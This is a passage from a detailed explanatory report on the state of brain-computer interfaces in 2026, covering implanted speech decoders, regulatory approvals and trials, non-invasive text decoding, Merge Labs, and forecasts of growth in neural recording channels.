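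The last row combines a speed and an error rate from different situations. The man averaged 56 words a minute in his own conversations. The 0.8% error rate comes from tests in which he repeated sentences from a screen. There, the interface got more than 99% of words right at about 31 words a minute when he tried to voice them, and 96.5% at about 50 words a minute when he only mouthed them. He came to prefer mouthing because it was less tiring.

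Of 183,060 sentences in daily use, the decoder got 53% exactly right, and the man corrected another 13% himself. He rated 26% as mostly correct, and the remaining 8% or so were wrong. He rated strictly, and some of his "sentences" were dozens of words long, so these figures probably understate how well people understood him. Before the implant, he communicated at 6 or 7 words a minute through an expert interpreter or a head-controlled mouse.

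Card and colleagues' system is a long way from a product. Wires run from the implants through the man's skin to a cart of networked computers, which he cannot take out of the house. His carers need about 20 minutes each day to connect him, after which he can use it on his own for up to 19 hours. A product would also have to work for other people, and Card and colleagues have reported this result for only one man.

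### Approved in China, experimental in the United States

On 13 March 2026 China's National Medical Products Administration approved NEO, an implant from the Shanghai company Neuracle. Its electrodes sit outside the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, and a decoder turns their signals into commands for an air-powered glove that closes the user's hand. Qazinform's *China greenlights world’s first invasive brain implant*, citing the state news agency Xinhua, reported 36 procedures before approval, 4 in feasibility trials and 32 in a trial at several hospitals. Every patient's grasp improved to some degree.

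NEO does much less than the speech implants. Business Standard's *China approves first brain-computer interface product for commercial use* attributes this partly to its position outside the membrane and its smaller number of channels. Regulators approved it only for patients aged 18 to 60 who have a stable injury to the spinal cord in the neck and cannot grasp but still have partial use of the upper arm, according to ECNS's *China approves world's first invasive BCI medical device* (2026). But NEO does decode an intended movement, and a company can lawfully sell it to patients, so China has reached the medical endpoint, at least in the narrow sense of an implant for paralysed people.

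More Chinese devices may follow. In July 2026, the regulator put an implant from NeuroXess, another Shanghai company, on a fast track for review (Qi, 2026, *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway*). The implant goes beneath the dura. In October 2026, China also approved an implant that stimulates the hearing pathway in the brainstem (人民網日本語版, 2026, *中国初の埋め込み型聴覚神経インターフェース製品が正式承認*), but that device works more like a cochlear implant, so it does not belong in the same comparison.

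No American company has reached this point. Neuralink announced on 25 November 2026 that the FDA had cleared it to start LINK, a pivotal trial in people with ALS. Silverman (2026) stressed in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that even a successful trial would not guarantee approval. Neuralink said more than 30 people had taken part in its earlier studies, but did not say how large the new trial would be or when it would end.

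Neuralink calls LINK the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. Its rival Synchron has also called a US trial of its own "pivotal", so whether LINK is the first depends on which trials one counts.

Most of what outsiders know about the performance of Neuralink's implant comes from its January 2026 report, "Two Years of Telepathy". Tesla Mag (2026), which compiles the company's announcements, gives these figures from it:

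- Twenty-one people had joined its trials worldwide.
- Able-bodied people using a mouse transmit 8 to 10 bits a second. Several participants had reached that range, and one exceeded 10 in his first week.
- Some participants typed up to 40 words a minute by assigning letters to imagined finger movements.
- Neuralink had recorded no serious harm caused by the device.

All of these figures are self-reported. "Several" and "up to" describe the best users, so typical performance is unclear. Bit rates are also hard to compare between laboratories because they depend on the test. Card and colleagues' participant scored 2.9 bits a second when choosing from a fine grid of targets and 1.67 with a coarse one. On the coarse grid, he did better with an ordinary eye tracker, scoring 2.59. Neuralink's figures could well be accurate, but an outside team would need to test typical users on a common task to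 confirm the claim "as fast as a mouse".

At the start of 2026, the company also said it would begin high-volume production that year and move to almost entirely automated surgery, according to Fierce Biotech's *Epia Neuro launches with BCI device to help stroke patients* (2026). Ten months later, its participant count had risen from 21 to "30+". Trial size may have limited that growth more than manufacturing did, but the pace is still slow for anyone hoping for a mass product.

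Synchron has had a worse year. Ten volunteers in the United States and Australia have used the first version of its stentrode, a mesh that sits in a blood vessel, to send messages, browse the web and shop. Synchron began a trial of a second, fully wireless version in the spring of 2026 but paused it in November because of a fault in the cable that carries signals from the mesh to the implanted electronics, according to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026), which drew on a story in WIRED. The company said it had found no safety problem and would resume the trial after improving the hardware, but gave no date. According to Medical Tubing and Extrusion, a trade publication, Synchron had earlier believed that this cable solved the problem of connecting the implant to its electronics.

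Paradromics, a company in Texas, is at an earlier stage. Surgeons at the University of Michigan implanted its wireless device in the first long-term participant in June 2026. Paradromics (2026) says she now uses it to speak through a synthetic voice, send texts and make phone calls. The study is an early feasibility trial at three hospitals, and Michigan Medicine says doctors will follow the participant for six years.

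Precision Neuroscience makes a thin film of electrodes that rests on the surface of the brain. Precision says doctors have placed the film in almost 100 patients, the most of any company described here. The FDA has cleared the film through its 510(k) route, which is for devices similar enough to ones already on sale, but only for use of up to 30 days. Patients therefore cannot keep it as a permanent interface, and Precision has yet to run its long-term study.

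### Why a working implant takes years to become a product

All of these implants require a surgeon to operate on the brain or thread a device into one of its blood vessels. Henderson, DeGray's surgeon, told Regalado that small implants were fairly low-risk and that the main hazard was a 3% to 5% chance of infection. A person who cannot speak may well accept that risk, but because of it companies still have to start with few patients and watch them closely.

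The implant then has to stay in place. Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, lost much of his signal within weeks of surgery in 2024 because the threads pulled out of his brain. He later said about 85% had come out and his brain had moved up to three times as much as the company expected, Popular Science reported in *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. Engineers changed how the software read the remaining electrodes, and his performance recovered. It reached 9.51 bits a second with 15% of the electrodes working, according to *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* on ElonX, a fan site that tracks the company's figures. Neuralink says it then made changes that improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants.

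Arbaugh's recovery shows that software can make up for a lot of lost hardware, but a healthy customer who had paid for an operation would probably be less willing to accept such a loss.

Even an implant that stays in place can fail slowly, as scar tissue forms around it or moisture gets into its materials. Paradromics argues that polymer threads like Neuralink's crack, peel or let in water over time, though it is a competitor and makes a different kind of electrode. The first person received a Neuralink implant less than three years ago, so nobody knows how well the threads will work after ten years.

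The best recent evidence on how long signals last is fairly encouraging. Card and colleagues found that after more than 19 months, over 90% of the electrodes in each of the man's arrays could still detect neurons firing. The decoder kept adjusting to small changes in the signal and stayed accurate. These results make it hard to argue that scarring ruins every implant quickly, but they don't show whether an implant would last for decades, or for as long in another patient.

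In the United States, companies gather the evidence for approval in stages:

1. The company applies for an investigational device exemption, which lets doctors use an unapproved device in a trial to collect data.
2. Early trials test the implant in a few people, mainly for safety. Engineers can still change the design.
3. The pivotal trial tests the final product in a group large enough for a statistical conclusion about whether it works.
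4. The company applies for premarket approval, the FDA's route for its highest-risk devices.
5. After approval, the company continues to watch for rare or late problems.

*全球超 30 人亲测*, a report on LINK by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the trial stages in similar terms. Neuralink took about three and a half years to get from the first stage to the third. The FDA refused its first application in 2022, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Expands Human Trials As 12 Patients Clock 15,000 Hours*. The agency gave permission for human tests in May 2023, the first implant followed in January 2024, and permission for the pivotal trial came in November 2026.

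The remaining steps are slow too. unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026) reports that LINK participants should expect to take part for about 24 months. It also cites a September 2026 document from a US commission on biotechnology that put the FDA's review of a new brain implant at 12 to 18 months. If Neuralink has to wait for complete results before it applies, these two periods total three to three and a half years. Recruiting patients and preparing the application would add to that, as would a hardware fault like Synchron's.

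Company predictions have been a poor guide to timing. Blackrock Neurotech makes the Utah array, and in 2021 its president, Florian Solzbacher, told Regalado that a home product had "always been 15 years away" but was now coming soon. Five years later, Card and colleagues' participant uses Blackrock's arrays at home, but as a trial volunteer.

### Why approval for healthy people is harder

Approval for patients would not extend to everyone else, because regulators weigh a device's risks against its benefits for a particular group. NEO's approval excludes even many paralysed people. LINK will measure whether patients control digital devices well enough to live more independently, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). That result would do little to support an application for healthy people, who can already use those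 devices without an implant. A company would need a new trial showing that the implant gives healthy volunteers some benefit that an ordinary computer cannot.

The same surgical risk also looks worse in a healthy person. At Henderson's infection rate of 3% to 5%, a million users would have 30,000 to 50,000 infections. Better surgery could greatly reduce that number, but the benefit would still have to justify the remaining risk.

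Neuralink's speech trial accepts people with a life expectancy of 12 months or more, according to Clinical Trials Finder. A few years of good performance could transform such a patient's remaining life, but a healthy 25-year-old might live with the implant for 60 years or need several operations to replace it. Even a very successful pivotal trial in ALS patients would provide little evidence about decades of use or repeated replacement.

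Some of the people best placed to build consumer implants don't want to. Krishna Shenoy, who helped lead BrainGate and was a paid consultant to Neuralink, told Regalado that he saw no technological barrier to them but opposed them, partly because only some people might be able to afford one. Donoghue said he did not want to put electrodes into people to make them better gamers. Solzbacher had received no requests from able-bodied people. In a 2016 Pew poll, 69% of Americans were worried about brain chips that would improve concentration or information processing. Opinions could change once people know a patient with an implant. Neuralink still plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement after it has shown consistent safety in patients, according to Contrary Research, which writes profiles of private companies.

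One former BCI researcher, who left for venture capital and private equity, has called all non-medical work in the field stuck, with the same obstacles as when the researcher wrote a thesis on the subject about 15 years earlier. The skull and the tissue around the brain blur signals recorded from outside the head. Electrodes on the brain's surface avoid this, but the researcher thought nobody would have them put under the skull for recreation. Electrodes inside the brain cause scarring, so a stimulating device has to use a stronger signal, which causes more scarring. The researcher thought drugs that suppress the immune system could prevent this but would largely rule out recreational use. Neuralink's speech trial excludes people with weakened immune systems, so those drugs would be an awkward fix even for patients.

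Someone replied that three newer methods, none of which existed 15 years earlier, avoid these obstacles: minimally invasive ultrasound, electrodes in blood vessels, and cell therapies that use light to control neurons. This is a fair answer to the claim that nothing has changed. The stentrode has worked in people without open-brain surgery or needles in the cortex, and Card and colleagues' results suggest that even needles can last longer than the researcher feared.

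But the reply is less convincing about healthy users. The stentrode leaves a permanent mesh in a blood vessel and cannot detect individual neurons, and its newest version is on hold. The highest-resolution ultrasound still needs an opening in the skull, which healthy people would want to avoid. The author whose report prompted the exchange agreed that people outside medicine would adopt BCIs slowly, but thought the devices could matter for AI safety without rapid adoption.

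## How much can be done without surgery?

The best non-surgical system for decoding text from brain activity gets about 60% of words right, and only when healthy people type on a real keyboard in a room-sized scanner. Headsets light enough to wear at home do far worse. No non-surgical device yet delivers information to the brain as well as the eyes and ears do. These devices still matter to which technology is achieved first, because a company could sell a headband to millions of people without persuading them to have surgery.

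### What gets through the skull

EEG measures voltage, and bone conducts electricity poorly. According to Dolan's *Scientists decode typed sentences from brain activity without surgery*, the skull both weakens and blurs the currents, so neighbouring patches of cortex look much alike from the scalp. Designers work around this by asking users to do something easy to detect, such as staring at a flickering letter or imagining a hand movement for several seconds. Even then, the results are modest. In one public benchmark cited in *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), software using EEG to distinguish four imagined movements was right 43.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

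Magnetic fields pass through bone almost undistorted, which gives MEG a sharper signal. But the brain's fields are minute compared with the Earth's, so the recording is done in a shielded room. Lévy and colleagues had to rebuild a keyboard with silver springs so that volunteers could type during MEG, because ordinary springs disturbed the recording. They hope that a newer sensor, the optically pumped magnetometer, will make MEG wearable, though the wearer would still need some way to cancel the Earth's field.

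Many different patterns of activity inside the head produce nearly the same field outside it, so a better sensor would not remove all the blur in EEG and MEG. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) argues that the blur comes from the way the fields spread, so even millions of sensors would not fix it. Aleph has an interest in this argument because it is developing a rival method, but the physics is sound.

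fMRI has the opposite weakness. It shows where activity is to within about 1 mm, roughly once a second, according to *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*. But it tracks blood, which takes several seconds to respond to neurons. *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings* explains that every word within that window affects each image. At 160 words a minute a speaker gets through about 13 words in five seconds, and fMRI mixes them together. Near-infrared light follows the same slow change in blood, and light also scatters in tissue.

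Ultrasound passes easily through soft tissue and bounces off moving red blood cells, so it can map blood flow in fine detail. But bone bends and weakens the waves, and the best images have come from people with part of the skull removed. In June 2026 Aleph published what it called the most detailed image yet of the vessels in a living human brain, taken through an intact skull with the help of microbubbles in the blood. If other groups can repeat this, it would be progress on imaging through bone. Nobody has decoded a thought from the image, though, and even a perfect view of blood flow would lag behind brain activity, as fMRI does.

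| Method | Spatial detail | Speed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Coarse; sums thousands of neurons | Milliseconds | Skull weakens and blurs the signal |
| MEG | Better than EEG, still blurred | Milliseconds | Needs magnetic shielding |
| fMRI | About 1 mm | About one image a second; blood responds over several seconds | Slow signal, large scanner |
| Near-infrared light | Coarse; outer few millimetres of cortex only | Seconds, because it tracks blood | Light scatters in tissue |
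| Ultrasound | About 0.1 mm in soft tissue | Seconds, when it tracks blood | Bone distorts the waves |

No row combines fine detail with millisecond speed. Electrodes in the cortex have both, at least for the small patch they sit in.

### Reading what people type

Two studies from 2023 made researchers take non-invasive language decoding seriously. Tang and colleagues used fMRI scans to guide a language model's output, and recovered the meaning of sentences that people were hearing. Défossez and colleagues used MEG to identify which segment of speech a person was listening to. The right segment was among their decoder's ten best guesses up to 41% of the time, against 0.1% by chance. But both studies decoded language that someone else had produced, and a person who wants to communicate needs a device that decodes what they are trying to say.

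In February 2025, Lévy and colleagues introduced Meta's Brain2Qwerty, which decodes language that the user produces. They recruited 35 healthy, skilled typists in Spain. Each volunteer read a short sentence one word at a time, waited 1.5 seconds, and typed it from memory without seeing the letters appear. Twenty people did this with EEG and twenty with MEG, including five who did both, in sessions of just under an hour.

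The decoder works in three stages:

1. A neural network takes the half-second of signal around each keystroke and estimates which key the person pressed.
2. A second network revises those estimates in the light of the rest of the sentence.
3. A language model trained on Spanish Wikipedia corrects the result towards ordinary Spanish.

For the sentence "las teorias reducen los numeros" (theories reduce numbers), the first stage produced "las tangpas re udnndl slindiis". The second improved it to "las geoolas redicen los numeios", and the third got it exactly right. The language model can also correct the typist's mistakes. One volunteer typed "ek benefucui syoera kis ruesgis", and the output was the intended "el beneficio supera los riesgos" (the benefit outweighs the risks). Like the implanted speech decoders, this one is accurate partly because it uses patterns in what people tend to write.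 Without the language model, the decoder got 68% of characters wrong in words that were not in its training data.

In the 2025 preprint, the decoder got 32% of characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG. Qubit's *Chip beültetése nélkül fordítja az agyi jeleket írott szavakra* (2026) reports slightly lower error rates of 29% and 65% in the version published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026, with 18% for the best participants. The gap matters more for consumers than either figure alone, because EEG is the method that fits in a headband, and its output was rarely intelligible.

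Meta announced a second version in June 2026. *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026) describes nine people who each typed during 10 hours of MEG recording, for a total of 22,000 sentences. The new model got 39% of words wrong on average. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* reports a 22% word error rate for the best participant.

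Counting wrong words is stricter than counting wrong characters, since one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. If 29% of characters were wrong and the errors were spread evenly, a five-letter word would be correct only about 18% of the time. An average of 61% of words right is therefore a large improvement on the first version. Some of the improvement probably came from recording each person for ten times as long, since Lévy and colleagues had already found that errors fell steadily as they added recording time.

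Meta and outside reporters disagree about whether the second version works live. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) calls it "capable of real-time sentence decoding". The Decoder and The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) both report that it cannot yet do this. Meta may mean that the model can work from a live recording, while the reporters mean that words do not appear as the user types. The first version did not work live, because it had to wait for the end of each sentence and be given the time of each keystroke.

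It is also unclear whether Brain2Qwerty reads words forming in the mind. Lévy and colleagues found that when it chose the wrong letter, that letter tended to be close to the right one on the keyboard, which suggests that it mainly reads commands to the fingers. The news site The Decoder reports that the second version also relies mainly on the motor cortex. A healthy user, whose keyboard already records what they type, would benefit only if the device worked without typing.

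Brain2Qwerty might work for paralysed people, since BrainGate's paralysed volunteers already type with an implant by attempting the finger movements. But it learns from examples in which the researchers know which key the person pressed and when, and someone who cannot move can't provide those. Lévy and colleagues suggest replacing typing with imagined typing, or building decoders that can be trained on healthy people and then used by others. They tested the first version on new sentences from the same volunteers, so it provides no evidence that a decoder would work for new people.

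### Reading what people hear

Most other work in 2026 studied people listening, because researchers know exactly what a listener heard and when. The results are weaker than for typing. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey, cites a study by Vélez and colleagues that recorded 10 hours of MEG per listener and tried to reconstruct whole sentences. The reconstructions got 65.8% of characters wrong.

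Decoders score higher on easier tasks. *MEG2text* (Yang and Duan, 2026) tests a decoder that only has to rank a list of candidate words. The right word was in its top ten 64% of the time, about 17 percentage points better than the previous published system. Yang and Duan work for a company, Uploading Inc, and published the result themselves. The gain didn't require a new scanner. It came partly from correcting mistakes in how earlier software trained and tested its decoders, and partly from a better rule for choosing between words.

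Their recordings came partly from *LibriBrain100* (2026), a dataset with about 80 hours of MEG from one person. *LibriBrain100* describes 80 hours per user as impractical for any real product, so it also includes about 40 minutes from each of 32 other people. A decoder that could adapt to a new user with only 40 minutes of their recordings would be much closer to a commercial product.

| Experiment | What the person did | Recording per person | Result |
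|---|---|---|---|
| Brain2Qwerty, first version, EEG | Typed memorised sentences | 0.9 hours | 65% of characters wrong |
| Brain2Qwerty, first version, MEG | Typed memorised sentences | 0.9 hours | 29% of characters wrong |
| Brain2Qwerty, second version, MEG | Typed sentences they had just heard | 10 hours | 39% of words wrong |
| Vélez and colleagues, MEG | Listened | 10 hours | 65.8% of characters wrong |
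| Yang and Duan, MEG | Listened | From 40 minutes to about 80 hours in *LibriBrain100* | Right word in the top ten 64% of the time |

Nobody in the table was only imagining words, which is what a consumer would most want to do.

Some researchers are trying to make decoders work on new people. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Subject-Invariant Cross-Modal Decoding of Perceived Speech from Brain Recordings*, trained a decoder on several listeners and then applied it to someone else. Combining fMRI with MEG improved its top-ten score by more than 10% over earlier methods, and it needed less than half as much training as a decoder trained on the target listener alone. This approach could shorten calibration, but a product that needed both an fMRI scanner and an MEG scanner would be no easier to sell than an implant.

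Some of the progress in this field may also be an illusion. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) compared decoding words one at a time with decoding them jointly as a sequence. Joint decoding of MEG recordings raised accuracy from 9.5% to 22.3%, but it did nearly as well on synthetic signals unrelated to brain activity. The software cut the recording at the start of each word, and the spacing of the cuts probably reveals how long each word is. A network that processes the whole sequence can then guess words from their lengths.

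Brain2Qwerty's first version also used recordings cut around each keystroke, which may have improved both its MEG and EEG results somewhat. Timing alone cannot explain most of the MEG result, because the EEG decoder had the same keystroke times and still got 65% of characters wrong. MEG's large advantage must therefore come mostly from the brain signal.

The underlying problem is noise. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) reports that researchers need to combine many repetitions of the same word to get usable performance. Repetition helps because the brain's response is similar each time while the noise differs, but it takes four repetitions to halve random noise and sixteen to quarter it. Listening to a word sixteen times is feasible in an experiment but impractical in everyday use, where writing the word down would be quicker.

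### Sending information in

To convey a word or an image directly, a device has to make particular neurons fire in a particular pattern, and non-surgical stimulators cannot yet target neurons that precisely.

Magnetic stimulation uses a coil held against the head. A brief pulse passes through the skull and drives a current in the cortex below, strong enough to make neurons fire. Over the motor cortex a pulse can make a finger twitch, and over the visual cortex it can make someone see a flash of light. Doctors also use repeated pulses to treat depression.

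Electrical stimulation passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp. Much of the current never enters the brain, and the rest mostly changes how readily neurons fire instead of making them fire. Researchers have reported effects on attention and memory, but these are usually small, and other laboratories have often failed to reproduce them.

Focused ultrasound can reach deeper into the brain. Several beams meet at one point, where they change the pressure around cells and alter how often the cells fire, according to an Il Sole 24 Ore article based on a report in *Nature*. The uses the article lists, from tinnitus to eating disorders, involve changing the brain's state rather than conveying information to the patient.

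All three methods act on thousands of neurons or more at a time, including neighbouring neurons that have quite different functions. They can send a message, but only very slowly. If each magnetic pulse makes a person see either a flash or no flash, spelling one letter takes about five pulses, and a five-letter word takes about 25. The same person could read that word off a screen in a fraction of a second.

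Genetic engineering could make stimulation more selective. Neurotech Reports' *Sonogenetics Offers Promise to Startup Neurotech Firms* describes sonogenetics, in which a gene therapy makes chosen cells sensitive to sound while the ultrasound source stays outside the brain tissue. The ultrasound could then affect one type of cell without affecting neighbouring cells of other types. But cells of the same type within the beam would still respond together, so sonogenetics alone would not produce a detailed pattern of neural activity.

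### Is it quicker to skip surgery?

Optimists have a good argument that research can move faster without surgery. Only about a hundred people worldwide have received an implanted interface in a clinical trial, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). By contrast, *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* cites a single study of non-invasive word decoding that used recordings from 723 people. Lévy and colleagues paid their volunteers 12 euros an hour and trained their model in about 12 hours on one graphics processor. Meta has since released its training code, so other laboratories can try to improve the decoder without surgery to insert an implant, or to remove one if an idea fails.

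Wearable devices would also be easier to sell because they carry no risk of infection or bleeding, owners can replace them every few years, and makers can skip FDA approval by making no medical claims. More users would provide more data, and the decoders have so far improved with more data.

Sceptics reply that these advantages belong to different machines. EEG headbands are cheap and wearable but barely decode text. MEG decodes text moderately well but needs a shielded room, so avoiding surgery has lowered the cost of the experiments but not of the product. More data can help a decoder use everything in the signal, but it cannot restore detail that never reached the sensor.

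But the second Brain2Qwerty showed that earlier decoders had left much of the MEG signal unused, so the sceptical point is easy to overstate. The point applies more strongly to headbands, where the signal is poorest. Even without decoding sentences, a headband might still sell for relaxation or games and so reach the consumer endpoint.

### Merge Labs and the meaning of "non-invasive"

Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, is the best-funded attempt to get a detailed signal without electrodes in the brain. It launched publicly on 15 January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the game developer Gabe Newell and others, according to Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026). Outlook Business' *What Is Merge Labs?* cites a report that OpenAI was among the largest contributors and that the deal valued Merge at around $850 million. OpenAI did not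 disclose its share.

OpenAI is also a research partner, and promises in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) to work with the company on AI models for science. It expects AI to speed up the bioengineering and to interpret a user's intent from limited, noisy signals. It describes Altman as a co-founder of Merge Labs "in a personal capacity".

Merge plans to connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes", send and receive information by means such as ultrasound, and avoid implants in brain tissue. Infobae's *Nueva startup de Sam Altman de tecnología cerebral con chips* (2026) reports that Merge would read activity indirectly, from changes in blood flow. Used alone, this method would have the same delay as fMRI. Molecules that responded to the neurons themselves could avoid the delay, which may be part of their appeal, but Merge has not published a design that shows whether its molecules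 would work this way.

Merge has no publicly known results in people either. The nearest evidence comes from Forest Neurotech, a non-profit where two of Merge's founders previously worked. Its team used ultrasound to detect brain signals linked to hearing in people with brain injuries, according to Infobae. Infobae also reports that Merge has not said what products it intends to sell. Merge says it thinks about its work "in decades rather than years", a much longer horizon than the few thousand days in which Altman thought superintelligence possible.

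It is doubtful that Merge's method would count as non-invasive. If the term means that nothing enters the body, it rules out both putting a molecule in the brain and using gene therapy to alter brain cells. Il Sole 24 Ore adds that Merge's sensors could sit just below the skull, and placing them there would require surgery. Avoiding brain tissue is less risky than inserting threads into it, as Neuralink does, but it does not mean that nothing enters the body.

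Other companies and laboratories are working on ways to put something in the brain without a surgeon opening the skull. Subsense, which Kurzweil has joined as an adviser, wants people to inhale nanoparticles through the nose (Oreskovic 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). A group at MIT uses living cells to carry electronic devices smaller than a cell into the brain, according to William Haseltine's *How Our Own Cells Could Implant The Next Generation*.

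Manifold's forecasting question about a million users covers only devices that need no surgery, so an injected or inhaled interface might count even though it puts material in the body. But it would be harder to bring to market than a headband. Regulators treat a gene therapy as a medicine, and a company would have to show that altering a healthy person's brain cells was worth the risk. Merge could therefore face trials as long as Neuralink's even if its interface needs no surgery.

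Bridge Neurotech, which came out of the same non-profit, has chosen the stricter meaning. In October 2026, it and Butterfly Network announced that Bridge would use Butterfly's ultrasound chips to image brain activity through the skull, without surgery "or other modifications to the body". Bridge has $13.5 million, about a twentieth of Merge's funding, and was only then enrolling volunteers for its first human study. Its plan would keep the regulatory advantages of a headband, but it has to image the brain through bone without help from molecules.

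### The wristband that consumers may buy instead

Meta also makes a neural wristband that uses electromyography (EMG) to measure the electrical activity of muscles as the wearer moves their fingers. Muscle signals at the wrist are much stronger than brain signals at the scalp, and they don't pass through the skull, which blurs brain signals.

*Promises and performance in brain–machine interfaces* (2026) compares Meta's wristband with Synchron's stentrode and Neuralink's implant, and finds that only Meta is aiming at the mass market. It credits Meta with using very large EMG datasets to build models that work across users, which non-invasive brain decoders have not yet achieved. This matters because buyers are much more likely to keep a device they can put on and use straight away.

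A wristband may be enough for someone who wants a brain-computer interface so they can control a computer without a keyboard. It needs no surgery and responds to small hand movements. But it records a command after it has left the brain and reached the muscles, so it cannot detect a word that the wearer thinks without moving, or anything else that the brain does not send to the hand. The wristband therefore falls outside the definition of a BCI, although *Promises and performance in brain–machine interfaces* classes it as a brain-machine interface. The same is true of CTRL-Labs' armband, which the company also called a brain-machine interface.

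The wristband's success might delay a popular device that does read the brain. A customer who can already control a computer by moving one finger slightly has less reason to buy a headband that does the same thing more slowly and with more mistakes.

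## Can an interface carry enough to enhance a healthy mind?

Faster communication alone would probably not do much for a healthy mind, because people already speak and type about as fast as they can decide what to say. A link that let a computer take part in a person's thinking could do far more, but it might need hundreds of millions of connections, and Neuralink's implant has only about a thousand electrodes. Devices that need only a few channels, such as stimulators that improve memory, are much closer to practical use, but their benefits so far are modest. The best evidence for them comes from epilepsy patients.

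### How fast neural recording has grown

Many long-range forecasts for brain interfaces start from the growth in the number of neurons researchers can record at the same time. *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (Stevenson and Kording, 2011) surveyed 56 studies going back to the 1950s and found that this number had doubled about every 7.4 years. It projected recordings of about 1,000 neurons by 2026. *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026) concludes that this has largely come true. Researchers now routinely record hundreds to thousands of neurons, often with Neuropixels, thin silicon probes used mainly in animals.

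The doubling time may have shortened since. According to xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), a neuroscience blog post, Stevenson had updated his estimate to six years. The post's own analysis gave more weight to the large recent recordings and found 4.5 years. A model in which progress speeds up fitted the data better and gave a current doubling time of 3.6 years. Stevenson then repeated the analysis and got 4.5 to 5.6 years, depending on the assumptions. His public record of new results, Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, still gives about seven years.

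The number of electrodes in human implants seems to have grown at a similar rate. BrainGate's first volunteers had 100 needle-shaped electrodes in 2004, and Neuralink's first had about 1,000 electrodes in 2024. A tenfold increase in 20 years is a doubling every six years, though two devices are weak evidence of a trend.

An advocate of enhancement on LessWrong listed the improvements that would make an implant interesting: extra computing power for the brain, a larger working memory, and communication without words. The advocate thought a computer would have to exchange signals with the brain much as the brain's own regions do with each other, which would take a few hundred million connections. For comparison, roughly 200 million fibres join the two halves of the brain. The advocate's figure is a judgement, and others on the forum have suggested thresholds of hundreds of thousands or millions.

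If the target is 300 million channels and the starting point is 1,000, the number of channels has to grow 300,000-fold. That takes slightly more than 18 doublings, since 18 doublings multiply the number by 262,144.

| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Years from 1,000 to 1 million | Years from 1,000 to 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years | Stevenson and Kording's original estimate | 74 | 135 |
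| 6 years | Stevenson's later estimate | 60 | 109 |
| 3.6 years | xcorr's accelerating model, if the rate then stayed constant | 36 | 66 |
| 2 years | Moore's law for transistors | 20 | 36 |
| 1 year | Hypothetical | 10 | 18 |

The top row matches Urban's estimate that devices would reach a million neurons around the end of the century. In the accelerating model the doubling time keeps shrinking, so xcorr projects a million neurons by 2045. Starting from 10,000 channels instead of 1,000 would bring the million-neuron date forward by about 25 years at the slowest rate and three at the fastest.

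The LessWrong advocate thought Merge Labs was aiming for connections on this scale and put its technology about 30 years away rather than 135, or at least a decade away with massive help from AI. To get from 1,000 to 300 million in 30 years, the number of connections would have to double about every 20 months. That is slightly faster than Moore's law, and nobody has sustained a rate close to that with electrodes.

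Some published extrapolations contain mistakes. Norman, a BCI developer, assumed that researchers could start by recording 10,000 neurons and that this number would double every 7.4 years. He concluded that they could record every neuron in a mouse's brain by 2030 and every neuron in a human's by 2104. But on his assumptions, it would take about 98 years to reach every neuron in the mouse's brain and about 172 years for the human's.

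### Channels, neurons and connections

These sums treat a channel, a neuron and a connection as the same thing, which makes the target look closer than it is. Musacchio explains that each recording site on a Neuropixels probe picks up several nearby neurons, and each neuron is picked up by several neighbouring sites, so software has to work out which pulses came from which neuron. The probe also has thousands of sites but reads only hundreds at a time, switching between them. In one experiment, researchers recorded from more than 6,000 sites in a mouse, but not all at once.

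Each surface electrode records a whole patch of cortex, so a film with 4,000 channels doesn't record 4,000 individual neurons. Norman assumed that each electrode inside the cortex records an average of one neuron.

Two-way connections are harder still. Stevenson and Kording counted only neurons that researchers could record. To write to the same neurons, a device would have to make each one fire without setting off its neighbours, and its designers would need to know which patterns of firing the brain could use. A device with a thousand good recording channels could therefore have few useful channels for sending signals to the brain.

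The trend could still speed up or slow down. xcorr found that the number of neurons researchers can record with light was doubling in just under two years, because phone cameras and telecommunications have made good light sensors cheap. But light scatters in tissue, which limits how deep these methods can record, and many of them require genetically altered neurons that glow when active. Chipmaking could also produce a sudden jump. According to Nautilus' *We’ve Got News for You About Supercharging Your Brain* (2022), Ken Shepard of Columbia University has built a half-inch chip with 65,000 electrodes, which he hopes to place on the visual cortex of blind people. That is six doublings beyond 1,000, or 44 years of progress at the original rate, counting electrodes rather than the neurons they can tell apart.

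### Damage, heat and data

Electrodes destroy neurons on their way into the brain. The neuroscientist Markus Meister's "butcher number" is the number of neurons a device destroys for each one it records. Norman puts it at about 200 for the Utah array and 2.5 for a Neuropixels probe.

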